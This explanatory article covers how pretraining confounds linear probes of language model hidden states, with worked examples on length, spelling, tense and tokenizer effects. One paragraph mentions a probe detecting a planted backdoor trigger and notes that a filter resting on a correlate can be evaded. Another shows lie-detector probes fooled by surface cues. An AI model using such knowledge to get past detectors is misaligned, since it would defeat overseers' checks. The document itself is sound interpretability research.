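# How pretraining confounds the interpretation of language models

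## Hidden states, probes and what a confound is

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it turns the input text into a prediction. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what a model has learned and how it produces its output. A typical study picks a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the tense of a verb, and looks for signs of it in the hidden states.

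Hidden states contain information beyond the concept being studied. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, uses trillions of words of web pages, papers and program code. It leaves information about spelling, grammar, layout and topic in the hidden states, whether or not any later task needs it. Some of this information varies with the concept. In a given collection of statements, for example, the true ones may also be longer, so an analyst might find length and report having found truth. Length is then a confound, a property that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. The link between length and truth is a spurious correlation because it holds in this collection but is not part of what truth means.

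### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. It gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 151,669 entries. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 262,144, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,560 of them in Gemma 4 E4B). At this stage the word "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

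Context comes in layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling operation) roughly as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention + MLP

where hₗ is the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each position on its own. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as *From Associations to Activations* (2026) lists. A sentence of twelve tokens therefore produces 384 hidden states, or about 1.6 million numbers, and an analyst can search all of them.

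Each layer adds its output to the existing state, so the state at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The word's identity stays in that sum unless a later layer cancels it. This is one reason surface information persists deep into a network.

### What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

In next-token pretraining, the model assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Masked-token pretraining, used for Google's BERT (2018), hides some of the tokens in a passage and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. In a next-token model, only the last token's state can draw on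 the whole sentence, so *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) used that state for next-token models and averaged the states of all tokens for masked-token models.

Both objectives reward whatever improves the model's predictions, whether that is a fact about the world or a common pattern in web pages. For example, a plural subject makes a plural verb more likely, a line that opens with "def" is probably Python, and a page that begins like a recipe will soon list ingredients. Neither objective has a separate term for grammar, topic or truth.

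The Allen Institute for AI has published one such pipeline in full. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. They then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. During fine-tuning, the model imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then practised on problems whose solutions a program can check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for all of this fine-tuning, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. Fine-tuning modifies the pretrained weights, so the finished model's hidden states depend on both pretraining and fine-tuning. The boundary between the two is not sharp, because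 Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a language model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes four parts: the model, the model's training data, the probe, and a separate labelled dataset for the probe. The probe's score depends on all four, although papers tend to report it as a fact about the model.

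The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps any number s to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "yes" when p exceeds one half, which is when w · h + b is positive. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a state lies. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, look for directions without labels. Many analysts prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier may itself compute the property from other information in the state, though *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the choice as still debated.

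Accuracy on the examples used to train a probe means little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of 4,097 examples, even a random one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of spurious correlations for this reason. Analysts therefore fit w and b on one part of the dataset and measure accuracy on another, a set-up that *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises. In cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been the test set, and average the ten scores. This detects patterns that arose by luck in the training examples, because they will not recur in the test examples, but it does not detect a spurious pattern that runs through the whole dataset.

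### Decoded, represented, used

A high held-out score directly supports only the claim that a readout can decode the property from the state, or, as it is usually put, that the state encodes the property. It doesn't imply that the model represents the property as such or that the model uses it, though papers easily move from the first claim to the second and then to the third.

A feature can be easy to decode even from an untrained network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features, meaning properties of the input. The easy one was the value of a single binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Before training, when the network's weights were still random, a linear readout recovered the easy feature with at least 98%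 accuracy. After training, the network output both features perfectly on new data, yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. When plotted along their two main directions of variation, the hidden states formed two clusters that followed the easy feature alone. A feature can therefore account for far more of the variation in the hidden states than another feature without mattering more to the output.

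What more representation requires is partly a philosophical question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that four conditions are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state helps cause that behaviour. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. A traveller who navigates by the map exhibits no behaviour related to the ink, so the map does not represent the ink. Yetman counts a successful probe as evidence for the first two conditions. That seems generous for the second, because an analyst can train a probe to extract information that the model's later layers cannot. Yetman also says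 that determining whether the system can exploit the information will probably take experiments that alter the state.

Showing that a model uses a property requires such experiments, because a model uses a property if changing it in the hidden state changes the output. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal probes, which test how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a probe's success as a hypothesis for causal tests. They also warn that low accuracy does not show that the property is absent, since the state may encode it in a form the probe cannot read.

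Decoding can be enough for practical purposes, such as a safety filter that only has to raise an alarm, as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Barez and colleagues give the example of a linear detector for a model with a planted hidden trigger. The detector distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives: 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every positive ranks below every negative.) But a filter that relies on a correlate of the danger works only while the two occur together, and anyone who wants to evade the filter has a motive to separate them.

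### Three places where a correlation can arise

The pretraining corpus is the earliest source of confounds. If encyclopaedia articles are both more accurate and more formal than forum posts, then hidden states that separate the two styles will also imperfectly separate true statements from false ones. The analyst did not create this correlation and, for most models, cannot inspect the corpus.

The data for the later task also introduces correlations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) point out in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a benchmark is only a proxy for a task, and may contain features that correlate with the right answer but are irrelevant to it. Suppose every horror film in a dataset got a bad review. Fine-tuning on that dataset can produce a model that answers "negative" whenever a review mentions zombies. A probe that detects horror in this model has found a feature the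 model uses, but it would be a mistake to call that feature sentiment. After a model has been pretrained and fine-tuned, it is hard to tell which stage put a property into its hidden states. Ravichander and colleagues raise this difficulty for models that start from pretrained word vectors.

The dataset that the analyst builds for the probe can also introduce a confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models under a plain assistant prompt, and false answers from the same models under prompts that told them to play a role, such as a flat-earther, so the prompt alone was enough to predict the label. They noticed this and made a second version in which both true and false answers followed the flat-earther prompt. For one published probe on Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. The prompt may not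 explain the whole drop, because the true answers in the second version are also less likely than the false ones and go against the prompt's instructions.

An analyst can repair the probe's dataset by rebalancing it, but this doesn't change the hidden states, which still carry whatever the model learned from the corpus and the later task. Correlations in the dataset and in the hidden states can also reinforce each other, for example when an analyst takes true sentences from an encyclopaedia that was also in the pretraining corpus.

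### A probe that reads only the correlate

In an invented example, an analyst has 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and wants to train a probe to detect truth. 95% of the true statements are long and 95% of the false ones are short. The probe learns a direction that tracks only length, so it classifies every long statement as true and every short one as false. The table gives its score on data like this and on two other sets of the same size.

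| Dataset | Long, true | Short, true | Long, false | Short, false | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the original | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 1,900 (95%) |
| Length independent of truth | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 (50%) |
| Correlation reversed | 50 | 950 | 950 | 50 | 100 (5%) |

The probe is the same in all three rows. Its accuracy is simply the share of statements in which length and truth agree.

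Cross-validation on the original data cannot show that the probe tracks length rather than truth. Each of the ten test parts holds 200 statements, about ten of which break the pattern, so the probe scores close to 95% on every part. A hundred times as much data of the same kind would only narrow the error bar around 95%. A probe that tracks truth but errs at random on one statement in twenty would also score 95%. On the other two datasets it would still score 95%, while the length probe's score falls to 50% and 5%.

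In the original data, the length probe gets all 100 of the statements that break the pattern wrong, while the truth probe gets about 95 of them right. But an analyst would have to suspect length to know to look at those statements separately, so a confound that nobody has thought of would go unnoticed in the average. Where the correlation is perfect, as with the flat-earther prompts, no examples break the pattern, so this check isn't possible.

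The length probe did find information about truth. In the original data, knowing a statement's length removes about 0.71 of the one bit of uncertainty about whether it is true. In the reversed data it removes just as much, and a new probe trained there would again reach 95% accuracy, with the signs of its weights reversed. In the independent data it removes none. Whether truth can be decoded from a state therefore depends on the dataset as well as the state.

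A probe may rely on length even when the hidden state also encodes truth, because real probes train on limited data, usually under a penalty for large weights. This favours directions along which the classes lie far apart, which gives length an advantage if simple features take up most of the variation, as Lampinen and colleagues found in their networks. With unlimited data, the probe should use truth instead, since a clean truth direction would score 100%. The state may also not encode the concept at all. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested this case with hidden states that lacked the concept but contained a feature correlated with it. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the feature were independent and rose as the correlation grew.

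Real probes can come close to the bottom row of the table. von Klinski and colleagues tested a lie probe trained on simple statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. On the role-play answers, each under its own prompt, it reached an AUROC of 0.899. They then asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, and supplied either a correct answer in the wrong brackets or a wrong answer in square brackets. The AUROC fell to 0.105, which means the probe ranked the wrong answer above the correct one in about 90% of pairs.

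More often the result is somewhere in between. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query requires. Accuracy was 94% on the ordinary test set and 60% on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The accuracy of a classifier given only which words occurred fell from 83% to 39%. The probe's accuracy evidently depended partly on wording, though some of the drop may be only because the misleading queries are harder. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reported worse results for probes of language learners' proficiency. Their average agreement with the official grades (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.587 on held-out texts of the same kind to 0.379 on texts from other collections, where the probes beat the baseline by just 0.043. The paper attributes the drop to correlates such as the writer's language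 and the topic.

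## How spelling gets into a model that never sees letters

Researchers can recover much of a token's spelling from its vector alone, the list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. The model doesn't get the spelling from the tokenizer, which replaces "cat" and "cats" with ID numbers that don't indicate that the words share three letters. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them only to improve the model's predictions, so there is no obvious reason for the vector of "cat" to contain information about its letters.

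### Reading letters out of token vectors

The first evidence concerns models from 2018 to 2021. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built SpellingBee, a small network that takes a single token vector and writes out the token's letters one at a time. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from RoBERTa-Large's vectors and 32.9% from GPT2-Medium's, but none from random vectors. Near-duplicates helped. A network that has learned to spell "dog" can guess "dogs" because the two vectors are close. When they removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training data, along with all words that shared its dictionary form, the scores fell to 17.7% and 16.5%.

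They also tested whether spelling helps a model predict text. They trained one RoBERTa-Large starting from random token vectors and another starting from vectors that already contained the spellings. After the first 1,000 training steps, the two models' losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. Starting with the spellings apparently made no lasting difference, but training could overwrite them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the spelling available throughout by averaging each token's vector with a second one computed from its bytes.

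Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small non-linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict whether a token contains it. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they reported an average F1 of 93.7, against 48.4 for random vectors. (F1 combines the share of tokens containing the letter that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The average is probably too high, because the same paper reports scores of 83 to 86 for the vowels. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, concluded that the published averages were the scores for the letter "z". When they ran the test over all letters, accuracy for GPT-J was 88.0%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

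Kaushal and Mahowald then looked for the source of this information. The probe found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, a smaller gap than there should be if the information came from alphabetical word lists. Frequent tokens were not easier for the probe, as they should have been if the source was passages that spell out common words. Grammar explained some of the information. About 12% of English words contain a "y" but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a word as an adverb also indicates much about its letters. A probe given only estimated parts of speech and name categories reached an F1 of 61.2.

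Kaushal and Mahowald also suspected that models learn spelling from the tokenizer's inconsistency. GPT's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and it cuts the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". These pieces occur in similar contexts, and their spelling connects them. To test this, they trained simple word vectors on text with 5% of the words split at random. The letter probe's F1 rose from 63.2 to 66.0, but it fell to 62.3 when half the words were split at random.

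Newer models can also spell when prompted. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models three examples and then prompted them to spell single tokens of five or more letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens entirely correctly and Amber-6.7B 58.86%, though each model was tested on its own set of tokens. All four models got more than 94% of first letters right. Accuracy fell at later letters but stayed above 70% up to the fifth.

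Hiraoka and Inui found only part of this spelling in the token vectors. A non-linear probe recovered over 80% of first letters in every model but Amber, and progressively fewer of the later letters. They also probed the hidden states at the point where the model was about to write each letter. There, accuracy jumped partway through the network, at a little under half its depth in LLaMA3-8B. They infer that the later layers reconstruct the spelling. Near the output, however, the probe may only be detecting the letter the model has already chosen.

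Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, avoided this problem by probing a word's own tokens in a sentence that had nothing to do with spelling. In all 16 open models they tested, a linear probe predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letter more accurately than predictions based on its length and unordered set of letters. About 70% of that advantage was already present in the token vectors. Hiraoka and Inui, by contrast, could not extract letters from token vectors with a linear probe. The results may differ partly because Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of the training data but not the tokens within them. A probe could therefore learn that the token "ing" ends in "g" and use that to predict the last letter of a word it was not trained on.

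### Separating spelling from meaning

You can't tell from a finished model which of these routes taught it spelling, so Sato and Sasano trained models from scratch on altered text. They used nanoGPT, a 12-layer next-token model, and about 13 billion tokens of web pages. Like Kaushal and Mahowald, they used probes to predict from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. For each letter, half the tokens contained it, so guessing would score 50%.

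For one altered corpus, they replaced each entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary with a fixed random string. "The cat saw the dog" might become "wub kez pim wub ral". This preserves grammar and the contexts in which words occur but makes their spelling arbitrary. For the other, they replaced each letter with a new random letter every time it occurred, so the same sentence might become "Qop zed nif bax huj", with two different strings for "the". This preserves only spaces, word lengths and capitals.

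They trained on all three corpora twice, once with an ordinary subword tokenizer, which splits rarer words into pieces, and once with every word as a single token. Sato and Sasano report these accuracies for the letter probe:

| Vocabulary | Original text | Words substituted | Letters randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When tokens are whole words, the tokenizer provides no information about letters. The 61.2% accuracy must therefore come from the text, most plausibly because English words with similar spellings tend to have related meanings or grammar. Accuracy drops to chance when substitution breaks that link but leaves the rest of the language intact.

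The 58.2% is more surprising, because Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%. The letters in that corpus are random, so they cannot be related to meaning, grammar or each other, and the excess must have come from the tokenizer. Accuracy was lower on the substituted corpus, perhaps because its fixed strings recur. A tokenizer can store the common ones whole, but it must split most random strings into pieces.

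### How merge rules leak letters

The tokenizer in these experiments uses byte-pair encoding. It starts from single letters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merge rules, always applying the highest-ranked rule that fits. Suppose that the list begins with b+c, followed by a+b, c+d and e+d. Two similar strings then come out differently:

- "abed" becomes a, b, e, d, then ab, e, d, then **ab, ed**.
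- "abcd" becomes a, b, c, d, then **a, bc, d**.

In the second string, b+c outranks a+b, so "b" joins "c" and can't join "a". The token "ab" can therefore stand directly before "ed" inside a word but never before "cd". Likewise, no token ending in "b" can stand directly before a token beginning with "c" inside a word, because the top rule always joins those two letters first. A model predicts the next token better if it gives tokens beginning with "c" a low probability after tokens ending in "b". To do that, it needs information about which tokens end in "b", and a probe can pick up the same information. Lower-ranked rules make some token pairs less likely rather than impossible.

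To test this, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three letters, and shuffled its merge rules. On text with random letters, the probe reached 62.4% accuracy. They then replaced each token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, which erased the traces of the merge rules, and accuracy fell to 50.1%.

The probe's accuracy at different positions within a token supports the explanation. For tokens at the start of a word, it scored 90.6% on the third letter, which is next to the following token, and 49.8% on the first letter, which has only a space before it.

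### Letter patterns, meaning and grammar

English spelling adds regularities of its own. For example, "ck" rarely begins a word and usually follows a short vowel, so one piece of a word limits what the next can contain. To measure this without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut every word into three-letter pieces, such as "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e" for "enterprise". The probe scored 80.3% on pieces from later in a word and 50.1% on pieces from the beginning. They attribute the 30-point gap to spelling constraints.

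That attribution looks too simple. The first piece of a word also constrains the second, and short words such as "the" stay whole under this cutting and keep their meaning and grammar. Meaning and grammar should raise the score on word-initial pieces above chance, as they apparently did when every word was a single token. It is unclear why the score was so low, so the 30 points are better read as a sign that spelling constraints matter than as a measure of how much.

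A probe can also infer letters from meaning. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all relate to sliding, so their vectors may lie close together, and a probe for "l" trained on two of them can predict the third. Sato and Sasano prevented this in the whole-word model by grouping words by the letter before the target, so that a probe tested on "sl" words had not been trained on any. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, or to 57.8% when they grouped words by the letter after the target instead. But grouping also separates endings such as "-ly" and "-ed", so some of the drop may be due to grammar.

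To test the effect of grammar, Sato and Sasano reduced the words in the training text to dictionary forms, turning "walked" into "walk". Accuracy was 58.2%, and 57.3% when they also removed suffixes such as "-ly" and "-ful". The size of the effect is uncertain because they compare these figures with the whole-word score of 61.2%, but describe training these models with a subword tokenizer, for which the comparison would be 66.7%. Grammatical endings therefore account for between three and nine points.

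These results come from small models trained on English. GPT-J's vectors yield far more information about spelling than nanoGPT's, and the experiments don't establish whether the same routes explain the difference. Sato and Sasano also could not exclude word lists and explicit spelling lessons in the web text.

### Token length confounds the letter probe

Token length confounds the letter probe. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so if an analyst picks tokens with and without "e" at random, those with it will be longer on average. A probe can then score above chance by detecting length. Kaushal and Mahowald's comparison with random vectors could not rule this out, because random vectors carry information about neither spelling nor length.

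Sato and Sasano ran the probe on randomly chosen tokens, then on a sample in which the tokens with and without each letter had the same distribution of lengths. GPT-J's score fell from 88.0% to 84.0%, and GPT-2's fell from 79.4% to 75.5%. Differences in length had inflated the scores, but they accounted for only 4 of GPT-J's 38 points above chance.

Word length matters far more for other questions about letters. Acharya and colleagues trained probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. Only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so predicting from length alone was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. For 14 of the 16 models, the probe did no better than the best predictor that used only simple properties of the word and the letter.

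Matching the lengths was not enough here, although the same control works for many other confounds. The best simple predictor still reached 61%, partly because a word without repeated letters can never give a count above one and about half of the questions with the answer "three" were about the letter "e". After Acharya and colleagues removed these shortcuts too, the simple predictor fell to 40.4%, and the probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models. The hidden states did contain information about letter counts, but the original test could not have shown it.

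### A past-tense probe that reads "-ed"

Spelling information in a model's hidden states can mislead an analyst who is studying something else, such as tense. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", so a hidden state that encodes a verb's ending contains a good proxy for tense. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 past-tense verbs, of which 800 are regular, like "walked", and 200 are irregular, like "sang", plus 1,000 present-tense verbs, ten of which happen to end in "-ed", like "need" and "feed". A probe that uses only the ending would classify 800 + 990 = 1,790 of the 2,000 verbs correctly, or 89.5%, but would get all 200 irregular past forms wrong.

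Testing a tense probe on verbs it was not trained on does not solve the problem, because "walked" and "jumped" have the same ending. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues took this precaution when they probed sentence encoders in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). They argued that models which treat words as unanalysed units must rely on the meaning of the sentence, but the argument is weakened because such models can pick up spelling during pretraining.

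A common control for memorisation also fails to detect probes that read word endings. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed for grammatical forms such as past tense and plural, and their linear probes scored roughly 90 to 100% at every layer in English. For a word split into several tokens, they used the hidden state of the last token, which for a regular past form may be just "ed". As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a random label for each word form. The control probe did much worse, so the original probes had not just memorised words. But the random labels are unrelated to endings, so a probe that reads "-ed" would easily pass this control.

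Irregular verbs provide a better test. An analyst can train the probe on regular verbs and then test it on "sang", "went", "need" and "feed". A probe that relies on the ending will label "sang" and "went" as present and "need" and "feed" as past, whereas one that tracks tense will label all four correctly. If the probe fails on the irregular forms, the analyst can train a new one on some irregular verbs and test it on others. If the new probe succeeds, the hidden states encode the tense of irregular verbs and the first probe relied on something else.

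Verbs such as "cut", whose past and present forms can look identical, are harder still because only the context gives the tense. But they introduce a new confound, since a probe may learn to detect "yesterday" instead. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) combined the token vectors of whole sentences before any layer had mixed in context, and could still predict tense with an F1 above 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Words such as "will" may have contributed as much as verb endings.

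An analyst can also measure how well a probing task can be solved from spelling alone. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) did this with a small network that had no pretraining and read the probing sentences letter by letter. If a probe on a language model does no better than such a network, its score is little evidence that the model encodes anything beyond spelling. A probe that does better may still rely on spelling for most of its answers.

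Models may also encode tense more abstractly. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama-3-8B. An SAE is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Some features responded to the past tense in several languages, which mark it with different letters. When they removed the features that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of their probes for grammatical properties fell to 61%. Llama-3-8B therefore probably encodes tense itself as well as the letters that usually mark it in English, and a probe trained mostly on regular English verbs could be using either.

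## Grammar that is encoded but not needed

A model's hidden states may also encode tense when its task doesn't require it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this by training models on a task for which tense was useless and then probing for it. The probe still recovered tense, and most of what it recovered came from pretraining.

### Training data in which tense never varies

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. Tense can matter here, since "She left" does not follow from "She will leave". But recovering tense from an inference model with a probe does not by itself show that the model relies on tense to draw inferences.

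Ravichander and colleagues ruled this out by choosing training data in which one grammatical property was the same in every example, so that property couldn't help a model choose between answers. From MultiNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. They built a second set in which every subject was singular and a third in which every direct object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size, in which tense and number varied as usual.

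They tested four versions of the encoder, the part of the model that turns a sentence into one vector. The simplest, a bag of words, adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. The other three used a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, and differed only in how they combined the network's states. All four started from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in a large corpus. After training each encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a small non-linear probe on a separate dataset, in which half the sentences were in the past tense. No verb whose tense determined the label appeared in both the training and test sets.

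For the bag of words, the probe recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy after past-tense-only training and 82.4% after ordinary training. Guessing would score 50%. For the recurrent encoders, the gap between the two kinds of training was 0.1 to 2 points. The results for number were similar, with a largest gap of 2.6 points. In two of the eight number comparisons, the probe did slightly better on the encoder that had seen only singulars.

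The researchers separated sentences by tense imperfectly. They used an automatic parser, and their rules agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. They also controlled only the tense of the main verb, so a sentence like "He said that she sings" could still include a present-tense verb. But if an encoder kept tense because the task rewarded it, removing nearly all of the reward should have lowered the score by more than a fraction of a point.

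### Two training tasks in one score

The GloVe vectors were the most likely source of the tense and number information. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues retrained the encoders on all of MultiNLI, once starting from GloVe and once from random vectors, and updated the vectors during training in both cases. Starting from random vectors instead of GloVe lowered the bag-of-words encoder's score for tense from 83.7% to 60.1%, and the recurrent encoders' scores from 75–82% to 61–63%. Scores for number fell by 4 to 11 points. The models also did 5 to 7 points worse at inference.

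Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe on such a model measures the effects of both inference training, which the analyst wants to study, and whatever training produced the word vectors. Inference training might teach an encoder about tense, but if the vectors already contain that information, the probing score will hardly change.

They also combined the two manipulations. The table shows the probe's accuracy for the bag of words, and the training sets within each column are the same size.

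| Word vectors at the start | Property in the training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varies | 82.4% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Pretrained | Never varies | 82.2% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Random | Varies | 61.3% | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Random | Never varies | 61.4% | 67.0% | 63.8% |

Pretrained vectors add about 21 points for tense and about 10 for number. Scores differ by about one point at most depending on whether the property could help with the task.

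The two lower rows are still above 50%. Ravichander and colleagues take this as a sign that even without pretraining, encoders pick up properties they do not need. A simpler explanation is that random vectors still distinguish each word from the others, so a probe can learn that sentences with "was" or "yesterday" tend to be about the past. The study didn't include a completely untrained encoder, which would have shown how much of the 61% this explains.

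More training on the task may slowly overwrite the grammatical information from pretraining. In the recurrent encoder that kept only its last state, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 80.4% after about 70,000 inference examples to 74.6% after all 393,000, and its accuracy for subject number fell from 81.5% to 71.8%. Accuracy did not decline this way for the bag of words, so the effect seems to depend on the architecture.

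### A letter inserted as noise

We can never be certain that a property of real sentences is useless for a task, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task with a property that was useless by design. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters "a" and "b", at most 30 letters long, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter. For example, "abba" entails "ab" but not "ba". They then inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer or to anything else in the strings.

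A probe on the final state of a recurrent encoder trained on 20,000 such pairs predicted whether the string contained a "c" well above chance. It also succeeded on three other versions of the data, including one in which a "c" appeared in both strings exactly when the hypothesis followed, so its presence revealed the answer. An analyst therefore could not tell from a high probing score whether the property was noise or a complete shortcut.

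As the hidden state shrank from 600 numbers to 10, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe became worse at detecting the "c". Making the probe larger or smaller had no consistent effect. A plausible reason the hidden state's size mattered is that training rewards the encoder for keeping the first letter and never penalises it for keeping anything else, so whatever fits in the remaining space can stay.

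These were small encoders that predated the field's shift to transformers, the design behind current language models. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. A state of 4,096 numbers has far more spare capacity than one of 600, which suggests that the problem has grown, but a toy task with three letters can't establish that. The closest later evidence comes from Li and Subramani, whose 25 models included pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open transformers. Their linear probes for grammatical forms scored high on both versions, so an analyst who probed only the tuned version could easily credit the tuning with grammar that the model already encoded before it. This is weaker evidence than the past-tense experiment, however, because following instructions may well require information about tense.

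### Pretraining on first letters and random labels

Pretraining might be expected to teach grammar because predicting words requires it. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) tested this by changing what the model had to predict. They pretrained the BERT architecture on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different objectives. Two were linguistically motivated: filling in hidden words, as in the original BERT, and spotting words that had been shuffled or replaced. The other three hid words too, but asked for something odd about each hidden token:

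- its first character
- the sum of its characters' numerical codes, reduced to one of five classes
- a label from 0 to 4 assigned at random.

They then probed every layer for nine properties with a small non-linear classifier and reported the result from the best layer. The table gives four of these properties. For the last column, the probe had to detect whether someone had swapped a noun or verb for another, which usually makes the sentence strange. The figures for an untrained BERT come from an earlier study that Alajrami and Aletras quote.

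| Objective | Tense | Subject number | Object number | Swapped word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 88.5% | 87.4% | 83.8% | 61.7% |
| Shuffled or replaced words | 87.8% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 59.6% |
| First character | 86.0% | 88.9% | 86.4% | 56.5% |
| Sum of character codes | 88.7% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 54.0% |
| Random label | 72.1% | 74.3% | 70.3% | 50.4% |
| No training | 63.8% | 67.4% | 63.7% | 50.6% |

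For tense and number, the model that predicted character sums did at least as well as the one that predicted words. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that models mainly learn which words occur together, whatever the objective, and that data and model size matter more than the objective.

The odd objectives still carry some information about language. A token determines its own first character and character sum, so a model that can guess the hidden word can also guess these. A context that calls for a past-tense verb, for example, changes the odds for the first letter. These objectives are perhaps better understood as less precise versions of word prediction, which may be enough for tense and number. They were less adequate for the swapped words, where meaning matters more and the scores drop from 61.7% to 54.0%.

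The result for random labels is harder to explain. The labels contain nothing to learn, yet the probe recovered tense with about 86% accuracy from two smaller models trained on them, practically the same as after word prediction. Alajrami and Aletras again point to words that occur together, but it is unclear why random labels would make a model learn which words do. They give no untrained baseline for the smaller models, so part of the 86% may not come from training.

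The random-vector encoders of Ravichander and colleagues scored about 61, 67 and 64% on the same three probing tasks, very close to the untrained BERT in the bottom row. Their above-chance scores therefore need not reflect anything they learned from inference training. The 20-point advantage of pretrained vectors for tense is not in doubt.

### Grammar from the neighbouring words

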